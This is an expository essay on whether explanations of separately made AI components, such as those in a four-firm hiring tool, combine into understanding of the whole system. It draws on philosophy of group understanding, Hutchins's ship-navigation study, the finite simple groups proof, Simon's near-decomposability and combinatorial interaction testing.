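# Do Partial Explanations of Many AI Components Add Up to an Understanding of the Whole System?

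## Components, explanations and the question of whether they add up

Few AI products are the work of a single organisation. The seller typically combines a large language model from one company, data licensed from another, software packages maintained by volunteers, and one or two rented services for narrow tasks such as turning speech into text. The people who made each part can usually explain something about why it behaves as it does, but nobody may be able to do the same for the whole product. Engineers, auditors and regulators need to know whether the separate explanations add up to an understanding of the whole. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the more general question of when knowledge of parts gives knowledge of a whole.

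*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early period of machine learning in which one organisation, and often one researcher, collected the data and chose, trained and tested the model. Data work was the first to move outside the organisation. Open collections such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, saved researchers the cost of making their own, and services such as Mechanical Turk sold data labelling. Transfer learning, which adapts an already trained model to a new task, then let researchers start from somebody else's model. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini made it common for one firm to train a base model on a large dataset and another to make a specialised product by training that model a little more on its own data. Hopkins and colleagues consider the change good on the whole, because specialisation lowers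 costs. They call the resulting network of models, datasets and suppliers an AI supply chain.

### A hiring tool and its graph

One of their examples is a hiring tool with four components, each owned by a different firm. The employer receives applications as scanned documents, and a text-recognition service turns each scan into plain text. A text extractor picks out the applicant's past jobs, dates and degrees. A scoring model uses these facts to estimate how well the applicant would do the job, and the employer's decision tool turns the estimate into a recommendation to interview or reject.

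Hopkins and colleagues draw such a chain as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a component, and an arrow runs from one component to another when the second uses the first.

| Node | Component | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Text-recognition service | Scanned application | Plain text |
| $v_1$ | Text extractor | Plain text | Jobs, dates, degrees |
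| $v_2$ | Scoring model | Jobs, dates, degrees | Estimate of quality |
| $v_3$ | Employer's decision tool | Estimate of quality | Interview or reject |

A component's parents are the nodes with an arrow directly into it. Its ancestors are all the nodes upstream of it, meaning those with a path of arrows leading to it. The scoring model has one parent, the extractor, and two ancestors, the extractor and the text-recognition service. The employer is downstream of all the other nodes.

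A straight line is the simplest shape such a graph can take, and its arrows are convenient. Text passes from $v_0$ to $v_1$ each time an application arrives, and the employer could in principle replace the text-recognition service with a rival's without changing the rest. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a special purpose, gives a different sort of arrow. The old model is used to make a new one, its descendant, and afterwards affects it only through the new model's parameters. Hopkins and colleagues use Lego bricks as an analogy for components that keep their character when joined, and a blended soup for the usual AI supply chain. In their formal version, more than one set of upstream steps could have produced a final component with exactly the same behaviour, so nobody can work back from the component alone to what went into it.

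Arrows can also form a loop. If a language model's customers publish text they wrote with it, and the developer scrapes that text to train the next version, the model is both upstream and downstream of its customers. The route through a graph may change from one use to the next. For example, a message may go to readers or to a review queue, depending on the result from a content filter. AI agents that choose their own tools as they work make the graph even harder to draw in advance.

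For real products the graph is usually incomplete. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a large graph of organisations rather than components by running an automated search over public documents from November 2022 onwards. It draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations. The researchers describe the links between actors as sparsely documented, and warn that public sources omit private deals and that their coverage is densest around the large model providers. A graph of who deals with whom also does not show which version of which model a given product runs on, which anyone trying to explain the product would need to know.

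### What counts as an explanation of the whole

A component is a model, dataset, software package or tool that is made separately and built into a larger system. What counts as a single component depends on who is looking at the system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor may see one component, while staff with internal access see a foundation model (a large general model that many products are built on), filters applied to its output, queues for human review and layers of customisation. The firm that sells the scoring model may also have bought half of it from others, in which case its explanation of the model already combines other people's explanations.

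An explanation is an account of why a component or system gives the outputs it does, which somebody can check against its behaviour. "The estimate fell because the record shows a three-year gap" is an explanation of the scoring model, because its owner can delete the gap, run the model again and see whether the estimate rises. A statement that the model is right 90 percent of the time describes its performance but doesn't explain any particular output. Many explanations of AI models are attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to an output.

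The difficulty for the employer shows up in the notation that Hopkins and colleagues use. Let $x$ be the applicant's file. The decision tool's own step is a function $h_3$, which works on the file and on the estimate that arrives from upstream. The whole route from file to recommendation is another function, $f_3$, and the two are related by

$$f_3(x) = h_3(x, f_2(x)),$$

where $f_2$ is in turn the whole route from file to estimate, with the extractor and the text-recognition service inside it. The employer owns $h_3$ and can study it at leisure. What a rejected applicant has run into is $f_3$.

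There are two ways to explain $f_3$. A composed explanation is built only from the four firms' explanations of their own steps. An end-to-end explanation comes from someone who can run and probe the whole system, for instance by altering a file in many small ways and seeing how the recommendation changes. Whether a downstream firm can get an end-to-end explanation depends partly on money. Hopkins and colleagues assume that the firm will rely on its suppliers' explanations, but they concede that it could instead send hundreds or thousands of altered queries upstream, at a cost many times higher.

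End-to-end explanations are the natural standard for judging composed ones, but they have a limitation. Neumann and Singh point out that an observer who treats an application as a single box avoids having to combine explanations along the chain but can't see how the application produces its outcomes. Someone who tests the hiring tool from outside may learn that two-column CVs do badly without learning which of the four firms should fix the problem. A composed explanation is more useful for finding that out, if it holds together.

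The two-column CV also illustrates an interaction, which is an effect on the output that depends on two or more components together and appears in none of them alone. Suppose the text-recognition service reads straight across the page, so that a job title in the left column runs into the dates of a short course in the right one. It gets every character right. The extractor, built for ordinary running text, attaches the nearest dates to the job, and nine years of work become three months. The scoring model then gives a low estimate, which would be right for someone with three months' experience. Neither the text-recognition firm's accuracy tests nor the extractor's trials on ordinary text reveal the fault, because it arises only when the two components are combined.

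Hopkins and colleagues use the phrase "hidden interactions" differently, for links between a component's ancestors that its maker cannot see. A firm might fine-tune a bought-in model on a dataset without knowing that the supplier had already trained the model on some of the same material. The new model may then be overconfident on the shared material, and the firm has no reason to look for the problem. Such unseen links can cause interactions, but interactions can also arise between components whose connection is visible, as in the hiring tool.

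### Understanding, and why people ask

Firms can write down explanations and send them to one another, but understanding is harder to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objects of understanding as more structured and interconnected than those of knowledge. Even understanding why a cup of coffee spilled involves connecting the spill with something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm traces back at least to Aristotle the view that a person who knows an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it did by learning its cause. Lynch reports in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* that many philosophers take a broader view, on which understanding is knowledge that involves grasping how things depend on one another.

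Philosophers disagree about what this grasping consists in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes some accounts that centre on having an explanation and others that centre on being able to manipulate a representation of the thing. For an AI system, this difference matters less than the point the accounts share, that someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say what would happen if something changed. A recruiter may know that the tool rejected an applicant, that the estimate was low and that the extractor recorded three months of experience, yet be unable to say whether the same person would have got through with a one-column CV or what to expect when the text-recognition firm releases a new version. Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can answer such questions when none of its members can.

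The question matters partly because institutions may come to depend on many AI components that no single body understands. The best-known statement of this worry is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power, because these institutions stay in line with human wishes partly through their need for human labour and thought. They also argue that people may lose the ability to understand AI decisions. The decisions may become too complex for people to review, the review may itself require more AI, and an oversight board may face an "intricate web of AI systems". Kulveit and colleagues do not frame this in terms of components, but they come close when they observe that a whole arrangement can drift while each system in it keeps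 to its own local specification. Their scenario is contested, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind it and behind a similar one by Kasirzadeh. The question about explanations does not depend on who is right, since it arises even with four firms and a hiring tool.

### Three questions in one

"Do the explanations add up?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them leaves the others open.

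In one sense, explanations of the parts add up if they logically determine the behaviour of the whole. Suppose that each of the four firms gives a true but possibly incomplete account of its component. Together, the accounts may or may not determine what the system recommends for a given application and why. For the two-column CV, they do if the text-recognition firm has described the order in which its service reads a page and the extractor's owner has described what happens to jumbled text. If each firm has described only how its component handles the inputs it thought to try, the accounts leave the outcome open, and cooperation between the firms won't help because none of them knows the missing fact.

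Even if the explanations together were enough to understand the whole system, the organisations that hold them might never combine them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge of risks stays within individual members of a supply chain, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality, and does not reach the end user. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes proprietary limits and gaps in documentation at each boundary between organisations, and quotes a machine-learning engineer whose attitude reflects them: "I am just using someone else's component." Neumann and Singh add that each party typically sees only what it manages, so no one can observe all the components and their interactions. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) find that people at the end of the chain also have limited visibility into what happens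 upstream.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* lists both siloed knowledge and risks that arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the system is in use. A disclosure rule could help with siloed knowledge, but it could do little about the interaction risks because no supplier has the information to disclose. Somebody would have to find it by testing the components together.

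The combined explanation also has to be usable. Even if the four firms pooled everything into a true and complete account, a recruiter with a few minutes for each application could not use it if it were several thousand pages long. Different people also need different explanations. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues note that people often want an explanation so that they can get a different decision, as when a rejected applicant tries to improve before applying again. That applicant needs to know that a one-column CV would have gone through. An auditor needs to know how many other people were rejected because of the same fault. The text-recognition firm needs to know, before it releases its next version, that somebody downstream depends on the order in which its service reads a page.

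## When a group can be said to understand something

The four firms behind the hiring tool might together hold every fact needed to explain why a two-column CV leads to a rejection, even though no employee of any firm could give the explanation. In such cases, people readily say that a company, a laboratory or a profession understands something. Philosophers disagree about whether such statements describe anything more than the people in the group. This matters in practice because a regulator who requires somebody to understand the tool has to decide whether the four firms can meet that requirement jointly.

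### Knowing a result on trust

Philosophers asked whether groups can know things before they asked whether groups can understand them. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors on the lifetime of charmed particles, which are short-lived subatomic particles. No author had the time to collect all the data or the expertise to carry out every step of the analysis, so none of them held all the evidence for the result. Either nobody knows the result, and the same is true of much of modern science, or people can know things from evidence that others hold. Hardwig preferred the second view, in which people know by trusting others. He also considered the idea that the team itself is the knower, so that its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

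His choice rests on the principle that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons for a claim, then A has good reasons to believe the claim too. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that A's reasons are largely reasons to trust B's character. B has to be truthful, competent, careful, and realistic about the limits of that competence. A can seldom check all of this, so scientific knowledge rests partly on trust.

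Understanding seems harder than knowledge to gain from someone else's word. If the extractor's owner is honest and competent and tells the employer that two-column CVs do badly, the employer then knows this, but still cannot say how a sidebar or a table would affect the result. Boyd (2021), in *Group Understanding*, sets out three conditions for understanding a claim, meant to be neutral between theories. The person must represent the claim and the reasons for it, the representation must be accurate, and the person must grasp how the reasons support the claim. To explain grasping, Boyd borrows a list of abilities from Alison Hills that includes following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.

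A listener has to work through what a speaker says to acquire these abilities, although philosophers dispute how far testimony alone can convey understanding. The 99 physicists divided the labour because none of them could do all of it, so none could acquire the others' grasp merely by believing their reports. Each physicist can therefore know the result by trusting the others, but it remains open whether any person or group fully understands how the evidence supports it.

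### Boyd's two accounts

Boyd distinguishes two accounts of group understanding. On the deflationary account, a group understands something when all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, whether a group understands something does not depend solely on whether its members do. Boyd thinks talk of groups understanding things should be taken literally, because people apply it to serious bodies such as research institutes, because groups solve problems and explain their solutions, and because people consult groups as experts. He does not claim that these reasons prove the point, and a sceptic can reject both accounts and treat such talk as a figure of speech.

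Boyd's first case against the deflationary account involves two historians of Rome. Celine believes that barbarian invasions were the main cause of the empire's fall, and Tamika believes that corruption was. In the story either cause would have been enough, so each has a true but incomplete explanation and understands the fall to a degree. As a pair, however, they cannot give a consistent explanation or agree on what follows from it, and someone who consulted them would be left confused. Boyd concludes that the group does not understand the fall even though every member does, and he calls this the problem of different bases. The firms behind the hiring tool could end up in a similar position if the text-recognition firm blamed the extractor for attaching the wrong dates and the extractor's owner blamed the jumbled text. Both problems are necessary for the fault, so each firm would have identified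 part of the cause, and the employer would receive two conflicting explanations.

The other objection is about how to combine the members' beliefs. Suppose an event has two joint causes and a group has three members. One member accepts only the first cause, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts both. If the group adopts the majority view on each cause, it accepts both and so has the full explanation. If the members vote directly on the full explanation, they reject it two to one. Boyd finds both procedures plausible and sees no obvious reason to prefer one. The problem is related to a well-known paradox in voting theory.

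The inflationary account avoids these problems but has one of its own, which Boyd calls distributed grasping. If grasping is an ability to use reasons, it is hard to see how a group could have it when no member does. He answers by comparing it with a physical grasp. A man has fallen into a fast river, and four friends hold the rope that will bring him in. None of them could keep hold of it alone, yet together they can pull him ashore. By analogy, a group grasps a claim and the reasons for it when two conditions hold:

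- The claim and the reasons have a representation somewhere in the group.
- The members rely on one another, in that each recognises that they are contributing to a shared goal and could not reach it alone.

In a large laboratory, teams may rely on one another, while each member relies directly only on teammates. This reliance has to be mutual. If several friends are holding a rope and one is strong enough to manage without the others, only he has a grasp of it. Similarly, if one student does all the work on a group project, only that student understands it.

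Boyd illustrates the idea with two car repair shops whose mechanics are equally skilled specialists. At Dependable Autobody, each mechanic trusts that the others have done their part. At Dysfunctional Autobody, nobody trusts anybody, and the mechanics constantly recheck one another's work. A car arrives with an odd noise caused by its brakes and alignment together. Both shops get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only Dependable could tell the owner why it occurred.

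The noise comes from an interaction between parts, like the fault with the two-column CV, so trust alone would not reveal its cause. If a brake specialist and an alignment specialist each found their own part within limits and trusted the other, they would return the car still making the noise. The mechanics at Dependable find the cause because they talk to each other, as Boyd describes. The suspicious mechanics at Dysfunctional, who look at each other's parts, might do as well if they shared what they found. Firms in an AI supply chain often rely on each other without having such conversations.

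Boyd also considers the objection that a group may produce understanding without possessing it. Several scientists can each tell a layperson one piece of a complex matter, and the layperson ends up understanding it while the scientists as a group do not. Boyd replies that at Dependable no individual ends up understanding how to repair the whole car, so the understanding must belong to the group. This reply assumes that someone or something must possess the understanding, which a sceptic about group understanding would question.

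### Cases where the group understands and its members do not

Malfatti (2022) argues in *Understanding phenomena* that a group can understand what none of its members does. In her theory, to understand a phenomenon is to reasonably endorse an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it. A mediator is a theory, model, map or other device through which people learn about the phenomenon. Endorsing a mediator means judging it good enough to find out truths with, so someone who accepts astrology only for the length of a dinner party does not endorse it. The endorsement is reasonable only if the mediator compares well with the alternatives and fits with what the person already thinks.

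Malfatti begins with a panel of experts who must recommend a treatment for COVID-19. They disagree about which account of the disease is best and settle on everybody's second choice, which turns out to be right. She sees two weaknesses in this example. The panel may have accepted the account only because its procedure produced it, and the panel was lucky, since another procedure might have led to a worse account.

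A second example avoids both weaknesses. A school asks its science teachers to answer pupils' questions about climate change. The teachers study the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and learn the theory of human-caused warming well, although each privately rejects it. As a group, they commit to presenting the scientific consensus because they regard it as evidence the group cannot ignore. Malfatti concludes that the group endorses the theory and understands climate change, although none of its members does.

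The example shows that a group's commitments can differ from those of its members. It is less helpful for the hiring tool, because each teacher can already answer a pupil's question about cycling to school instead of driving. The teachers lack conviction, whereas the staff of the four firms lack the ability to answer. Malfatti concedes in a note that the group in her example meets one of her conditions, that the theory be intelligible, only because each member meets it. She suggests that a modified case could give the group abilities that no member has, and that a single condition met only by the group may be enough to make understanding collective.

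In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) holds that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it. He argues that nobody can inspect another person's private mental states, and that people judge whether a mental picture is right by what it enables its owner to do. Memorising one answer does not amount to understanding, because that answer fails when the question changes.

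Whether a group has such abilities as a group depends, for Delarivière, on whether people can usefully predict and explain its behaviour by treating it as a single agent with beliefs, aims and methods. He adapts this test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To show how it works, he imagines three groups, all of which display the relevant abilities in an exam:

| Group | How it answers the exam | Does treating it as one agent help? |
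|---|---|---|
| Composite Class | Each member adds their own answers | No, the answers are too fragmented |
| Summative Class | It gives the answers that most members agree on | Yes, but only as shorthand for the members |
| Expert Planet | Each inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain | Yes, and talk of the members cannot replace it |

The Expert Planet is a deliberately absurd example. Delarivière argues that if even this group does not understand, no group does. He calls a group's understanding emergent when it cannot be straightforwardly translated into properties of the members. Emergence comes in degrees. If one member answers all the theoretical questions and another does the exercises, an observer can easily trace each answer to a person. As the procedure for choosing or altering the members' contributions becomes more complicated, more of the credit goes to the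 procedure. Delarivière compares this with making a novel out of every other sentence of existing books. Each sentence still has its original author, but the novel's character comes from the person who chose the sentences. He does not claim to have shown that any real group qualifies.

On his account, the more emergent a group's understanding is, the less an observer can tell which member is responsible for which part of an answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine explanations of components. A group like the Expert Planet could explain the hiring tool correctly, but its members would understand the group's own workings no better than they had understood the tool. An auditor would have to test the group's answers from outside before relying on them.

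### Contributions without a group mind

Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks that arguments of this kind posit an extra thinker where there are only people working together. In distributed cognition, as he defines it, several agents intentionally solve a problem, each contributing knowledge or skill. Group-level cognition would also require the group itself to have states that represent the problem and aim at solving it. He grants that such a group is possible in principle, but disputes the claim by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing Group Cognition*, that some ordinary groups already qualify.

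Part of his case concerns grammar. "We lifted the piano" can mean that each of us lifted it separately, or that we lifted it together. In logical notation, with $x$ ranging over the members of the group and $e$ over events, the two readings are

$$\forall x\, \exists e\,(\text{agent}(e,x) \wedge \text{lifting}(e,\text{piano}))$$

$$\exists e\, \forall x\,(\text{agent}(e,x) \wedge \text{lifting}(e,\text{piano}))$$

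The lower formula describes one event in which the piano goes up, and each member is an agent of that event. It has no symbol for the group as an additional agent, and the sentence can be true without such an agent. "We solved the crossword" works the same way.

Ludwig considers a team that assembles a radio, in which each member knows some of the steps and which members know the rest. He argues that the members' separate skills, together with their prompting of one another, already explain how the radio gets built, although it is natural to say that the team knows how to build it and no member does. He also imagines three people who solve a problem in turn, each working on it for a lifetime and leaving the unfinished work to the next. They solved it, but they were never alive at the same time, so there was never a group to do the thinking. When no member of a team has the whole solution,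 he says, its representation is spread across them, as the design of a house may be spread across blueprints for its different floors.

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone rely on the parity principle that if a group handles a task through a process that would count as cognitive inside one person's head, the group is performing that cognitive process. Ludwig argues that this principle is false if "the same process" means only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, because what happens in between matters to whether something is thinking. If the steps in between must match too, Ludwig considers the principle useless, because someone must show that the group's steps are cognitive before it can apply.

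Delarivière follows Dennett in seeing no line between a real agent and something that people can usefully treat as one. Ludwig insists on that line, and holds that unless a system represents a problem and tries to solve it, it only acts as if it were solving it. No test of a group could settle this disagreement, but the two can agree on what a given group is able to do. Ludwig accepts, for example, that a team may build a radio that no member could build alone. The disagreement therefore matters less to someone who needs the hiring tool repaired than to someone asking whether the four firms make up an agent.

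### Fixing a ship's position

Writers on both sides refer to Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship he calls the Palau. Near land, the navigation team works out the ship's position every few minutes. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks ashore. A recorder telephones the choice to two bearing takers, one on each side of the bridge, and tells them when to take readings. Each points a telescopic sight at a landmark and reads its bearing, its direction in degrees from true north. The sight gets its reference direction from the ship's gyrocompass.

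The recorder notes the bearings in a log and relays them to the plotter, who draws a line on the chart through each landmark in the reported direction. The ship must lie on each of these lines, so two would fix its position and the third provides a check. The three lines rarely cross at one point, but if they form a small triangle, the bearings agree well. A large triangle means something is wrong, but the plotter cannot tell from it which bearing to distrust. The plotter then works out where the ship should be at the next fix and chooses landmarks for it.

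A bearing taker can do this job without knowing how the plotter will use the number. But the navy's quartermasters typically start as bearing takers and work their way up, so a plotter has usually done the other jobs. On the open sea, one quartermaster can carry out the whole procedure alone, and near land the team divides the work mainly because one person could not do it fast enough. Dividing the work therefore does not by itself show that the team understands something its members do not. Boyd argues that the Palau's safe return after a serious malfunction is a reason to believe in group knowledge, because no crew member had all the knowledge required. The passage he quotes from Hutchins supports only the weaker claim that no single person acting alone could have kept control of the ship.

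The malfunction itself is a better test. As the Palau was entering harbour it lost its propulsion, and then the use of its gyrocompass. The bearing takers could now read directions only relative to the ship's bow, so the team had to calculate each bearing:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

Deviation is the error that the ship's magnetism causes in its magnetic compass, and variation is the difference between magnetic and true north. Compass heading, deviation and variation add up to the ship's true heading. This is the same for all landmarks sighted at the same moment, so a team can save effort by working it out once. At first the plotter and the recorder divided the arithmetic haphazardly. Over several dozen lines of position they settled into a stable and efficient division that neither had planned. Hutchins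 concluded that the organisation had found the solution before any of its members had.

Ludwig cites Hutchins without discussing this episode, but his account of a laboratory game fits it. Players had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. Over repeated rounds, some came to adjust their numbers a lot and others hardly at all, which improved the group's results. Ludwig allows that each player may have learned how to contribute better. But if the improvement came about in a way nobody intended, he would say that the players got better at the task without learning how to do it better. Likewise, the crew of the Palau worked out the ship's position on purpose, while their division of labour emerged from their adjustments to each other.

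Delarivière's emphasis on a range of abilities supports a similar conclusion. The crew could fix the ship's position, but Hutchins gives little reason to think that at the time they could have said why they had come to do the sums in that order, or what would happen if someone new took over the recorder's job. Hutchins could answer both questions because he had recordings of the whole team at work, which put him in the position of someone with an end-to-end explanation.

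### The classification of finite simple groups

A community of mathematicians once had strong grounds for thinking that the parts of its work added up, although one part was missing. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be performed one after another and can each be undone, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of three kinds of infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

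About a hundred mathematicians proved the theorem in several hundred journal articles that run to more than ten thousand pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who in 1972 had set out a programme for finishing the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published his long manuscript on one difficult class, the quasithin groups, and other specialists counted the case as settled. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

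In *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2004), Aschbacher wrote that in the mid-1980s he would have called the classification a theorem. By the mid-1990s the experts had become aware of a gap in the proof, and he knew that the classification was not formally a theorem, but he still often called it one.

Hardwig's conditions do not expose the mistake. The specialists were honest and highly competent, and each had good reasons to believe that somebody else had good reasons to consider the quasithin case closed. Their shared belief about the proof was still false. His requirement that people be realistic about their own competence comes closest to exposing the mistake, but the specialists misjudged how much work a colleague had finished and did not overestimate their own skill.

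On Boyd's definition, the community of 1983 met the condition of mutual reliance about as well as any large group could, but it failed the other condition because no complete representation of the reasons existed anywhere in the group. Observing how the members worked together would not have revealed this, because they relied on the missing part just as they relied on the finished ones. A test of general abilities would probably have missed it too, since group theorists could explain the proof's strategy, apply the theorem to other problems and answer detailed questions about the parts they had worked on. Only a question about the details of the quasithin case would have exposed the gap.

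The classification also resembles Ludwig's story of successive lifetimes, because Gorenstein, who had coordinated the proof, died in 1992, before others completed it. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because they relied on a wrong value for a quantity associated with one of the sporadic groups. The wrong value came from another part of the proof, so a specialist who checked only the part with the omission, using that value, would have found nothing wrong.

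Aschbacher thought it almost certain that so long a proof contained errors, but very unlikely that any one of them would be hard to repair. That is a reasonable judgement about slips in calculation, but it depends heavily on the errors being local, as shown by the quasithin case, which took 1,200 pages to repair.

### A working definition for engineers

Engineers who build AI systems can choose a definition of collective understanding that leaves the question of group minds aside. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose that developers treat human understanding as a requirement in its own right, even where people are no longer needed to catch a system's errors. They define collective understanding as a capacity that a group has when its members

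- understand different things that complement each other,
- can find and combine the expertise they need,
- can examine their disagreements, and
- can maintain or renew this capacity as evidence or membership changes.

A group can understand something even if no member understands all of it and the members disagree. A database that contains the answer can help the group, but the group also needs people who can connect it with what they know.

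This definition avoids several of the objections above. It assumes no collective mind, so Ludwig's objection does not apply, although he might add that it describes ordinary cooperation. It requires no collective verdict, so the group needs no procedure for combining its members' beliefs. Celine and Tamika could satisfy it if they examined their disagreement and found that both causes were real. The renewal condition also addresses a problem that Boyd's account leaves open, which is that a group can lose its understanding when people leave. Group theorists have faced this problem. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon set out to write a new, more unified proof of the classification, partly so that mathematicians outside the generation that produced the first proof could follow it.

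Most of the remaining difficulties lie in the word "combine". If the text-recognition firm's engineer and the extractor's engineer meet, at least one of them has to understand enough of the other's explanation to see that reading text straight across the page will attach the wrong dates to a job. If neither can, the problem of distributed grasping returns. The definition also doesn't require the members' separate understandings to cover the whole system between them. The group theorists of 1983 would have met the definition despite the gap in the quasithin case. They had complementary expertise and knew whom to ask, and they had no disagreement about that case to examine because they all believed it was closed. The same community later noticed and repaired the gap, which counts in the definition's favour, but this took about two decades.

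Zhu and colleagues applied their approach to two hypothetical cases, an energy technology discovered by an AI and a decision about public investment, but did not measure whether anybody's understanding improved. They do say that a testable requirement should specify a task, the tools people may use, the criteria and assessor, and the event that triggers a new test. For the hiring tool, the task could be to predict what it will do with a CV layout that none of the firms has tried, and to give a reason, before anybody runs it. The four firms would answer jointly and repeat the test whenever one of them released a new version. Zhu and colleagues assign such assessments to named people or organisations, but the four firms are managed separately and would first have to agree on who that should be.

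## When the behaviour of the parts fixes the behaviour of the whole

Joint tests like the one for the hiring tool matter because a system can depend on its parts in a way that makes each separate explanation useless on its own. Suppose a system has two components, each of which emits a random bit, a 0 or a 1 with equal chances. The system outputs 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. An expert on the first component who sees it emit a 1 learns nothing about the output, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Somebody who sees both bits knows the output exactly. Information theorists describe this with mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $A$ and $B$ are the two bits and $Y$ is the output, then, measured in bits,

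$$I(A;Y) = 0, \qquad I(B;Y) = 0, \qquad I(A,B;Y) = 1.$$

Suppose a system of three components outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two of the three experts can pool everything they know and still have only a 50% chance of guessing the output, because the third bit decides it. With twenty such components, nineteen experts together know as little about the output as any one of them alone.

These zeros apply to someone who cannot see the missing bit. An engineer who can run the whole system can hold one bit fixed, flip the other, and see the output change every time. An end-to-end explanation is therefore easy to get here, even though averages taken one component at a time show nothing.

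A similar pattern occurs in data about people. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) describes training data that are unbiased for each of two protected attributes separately but biased for the two together. A hiring tool that learned from such data might accept all the younger women, all the older men and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each sex and half of each age group, so an auditor who compares acceptance rates for one attribute at a time finds no difference.

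### Simon's near-decomposability

Most systems that people manage to understand are not like this, and the economist Herbert Simon offered an explanation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour, so their internal details do not affect it.

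Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later each room is at nearly one temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later the whole building is at nearly one temperature. One temperature reading per room is enough to describe what happens after the first few hours.

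Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. The rate is large if the two share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. In a table of these rates that lists the cubicles of each room together, the large rates fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small value $\varepsilon$. Fewer systems meet this condition as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. Simon thought that only a tiny share of all conceivable systems would meet it, but that such systems are common in nature and society. For example, forces within a molecule are usually stronger than forces between molecules, and employees usually deal more with their own department than with others. He added that people may be largely unable to observe or understand complex systems without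 this structure.

He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors of an economy. If several components of a product call the same foundation model, that model may be in a similar position.

### Checking an AI system for separable parts

An engineer could build a table like Simon's for the hiring tool by changing one component at a time and measuring how the others respond. They could, for instance, replace the text-recognition service with a rival that scores equally well on text-recognition tests, run the same applications again, and record how often the extractor's output changes. Repeating this for each component fills the table. If the entries between two firms' components are all small, each firm can explain its own part without asking much about the other's. What counts as small depends on the purpose, and an employer might accept one changed recommendation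 per thousand.

Averages can mislead here too. If only two applicants in a hundred send two-column CVs, the link between the text-recognition service and the extractor is very strong for those two but looks weak across all applications. The engineer would need a separate table for each kind of input likely to behave differently, and would have to think of those kinds beforehand. According to *Simon on complexity* (2013), non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, is a problem for the near-decomposability view and does not appear in Simon's 1962 paper.

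A table with one entry per pair also leaves out joint effects. In the system with differing bits, neither component influences the other at all, so the entry between them is zero. The engineer has to change both and compare four runs. Let $Y_{00}$ be the output with both components unchanged, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ the outputs after a change to one of them, and $Y_{11}$ the output after a change to both. The interaction is

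$$Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00},$$

which is zero when the effects of the two changes simply add up. Suppose the hiring tool gives a two-column CV an estimate of 20 out of 100. It would give 80 with a text-recognition service that respects columns, 80 with an extractor that can cope with jumbled text, and also 80 with both. The interaction is $80 - 80 - 80 + 20 = -60$. Each improvement is worth 60 points alone and nothing once the other is in place.

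Software engineers have long dealt with faults of this kind. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), which concerns the software that surrounds a language model and connects it to tools, traces the problem back to research on features that work separately and clash when combined. One response is combinatorial interaction testing, which looks for faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger. Twenty components with two versions each have more than a million combinations, so testers usually aim to include every pair of versions in at least one test. For three components, four tests out of the possible eight are enough:

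| Test | Text-recognition service | Extractor | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
| 4 | New | New | Old |

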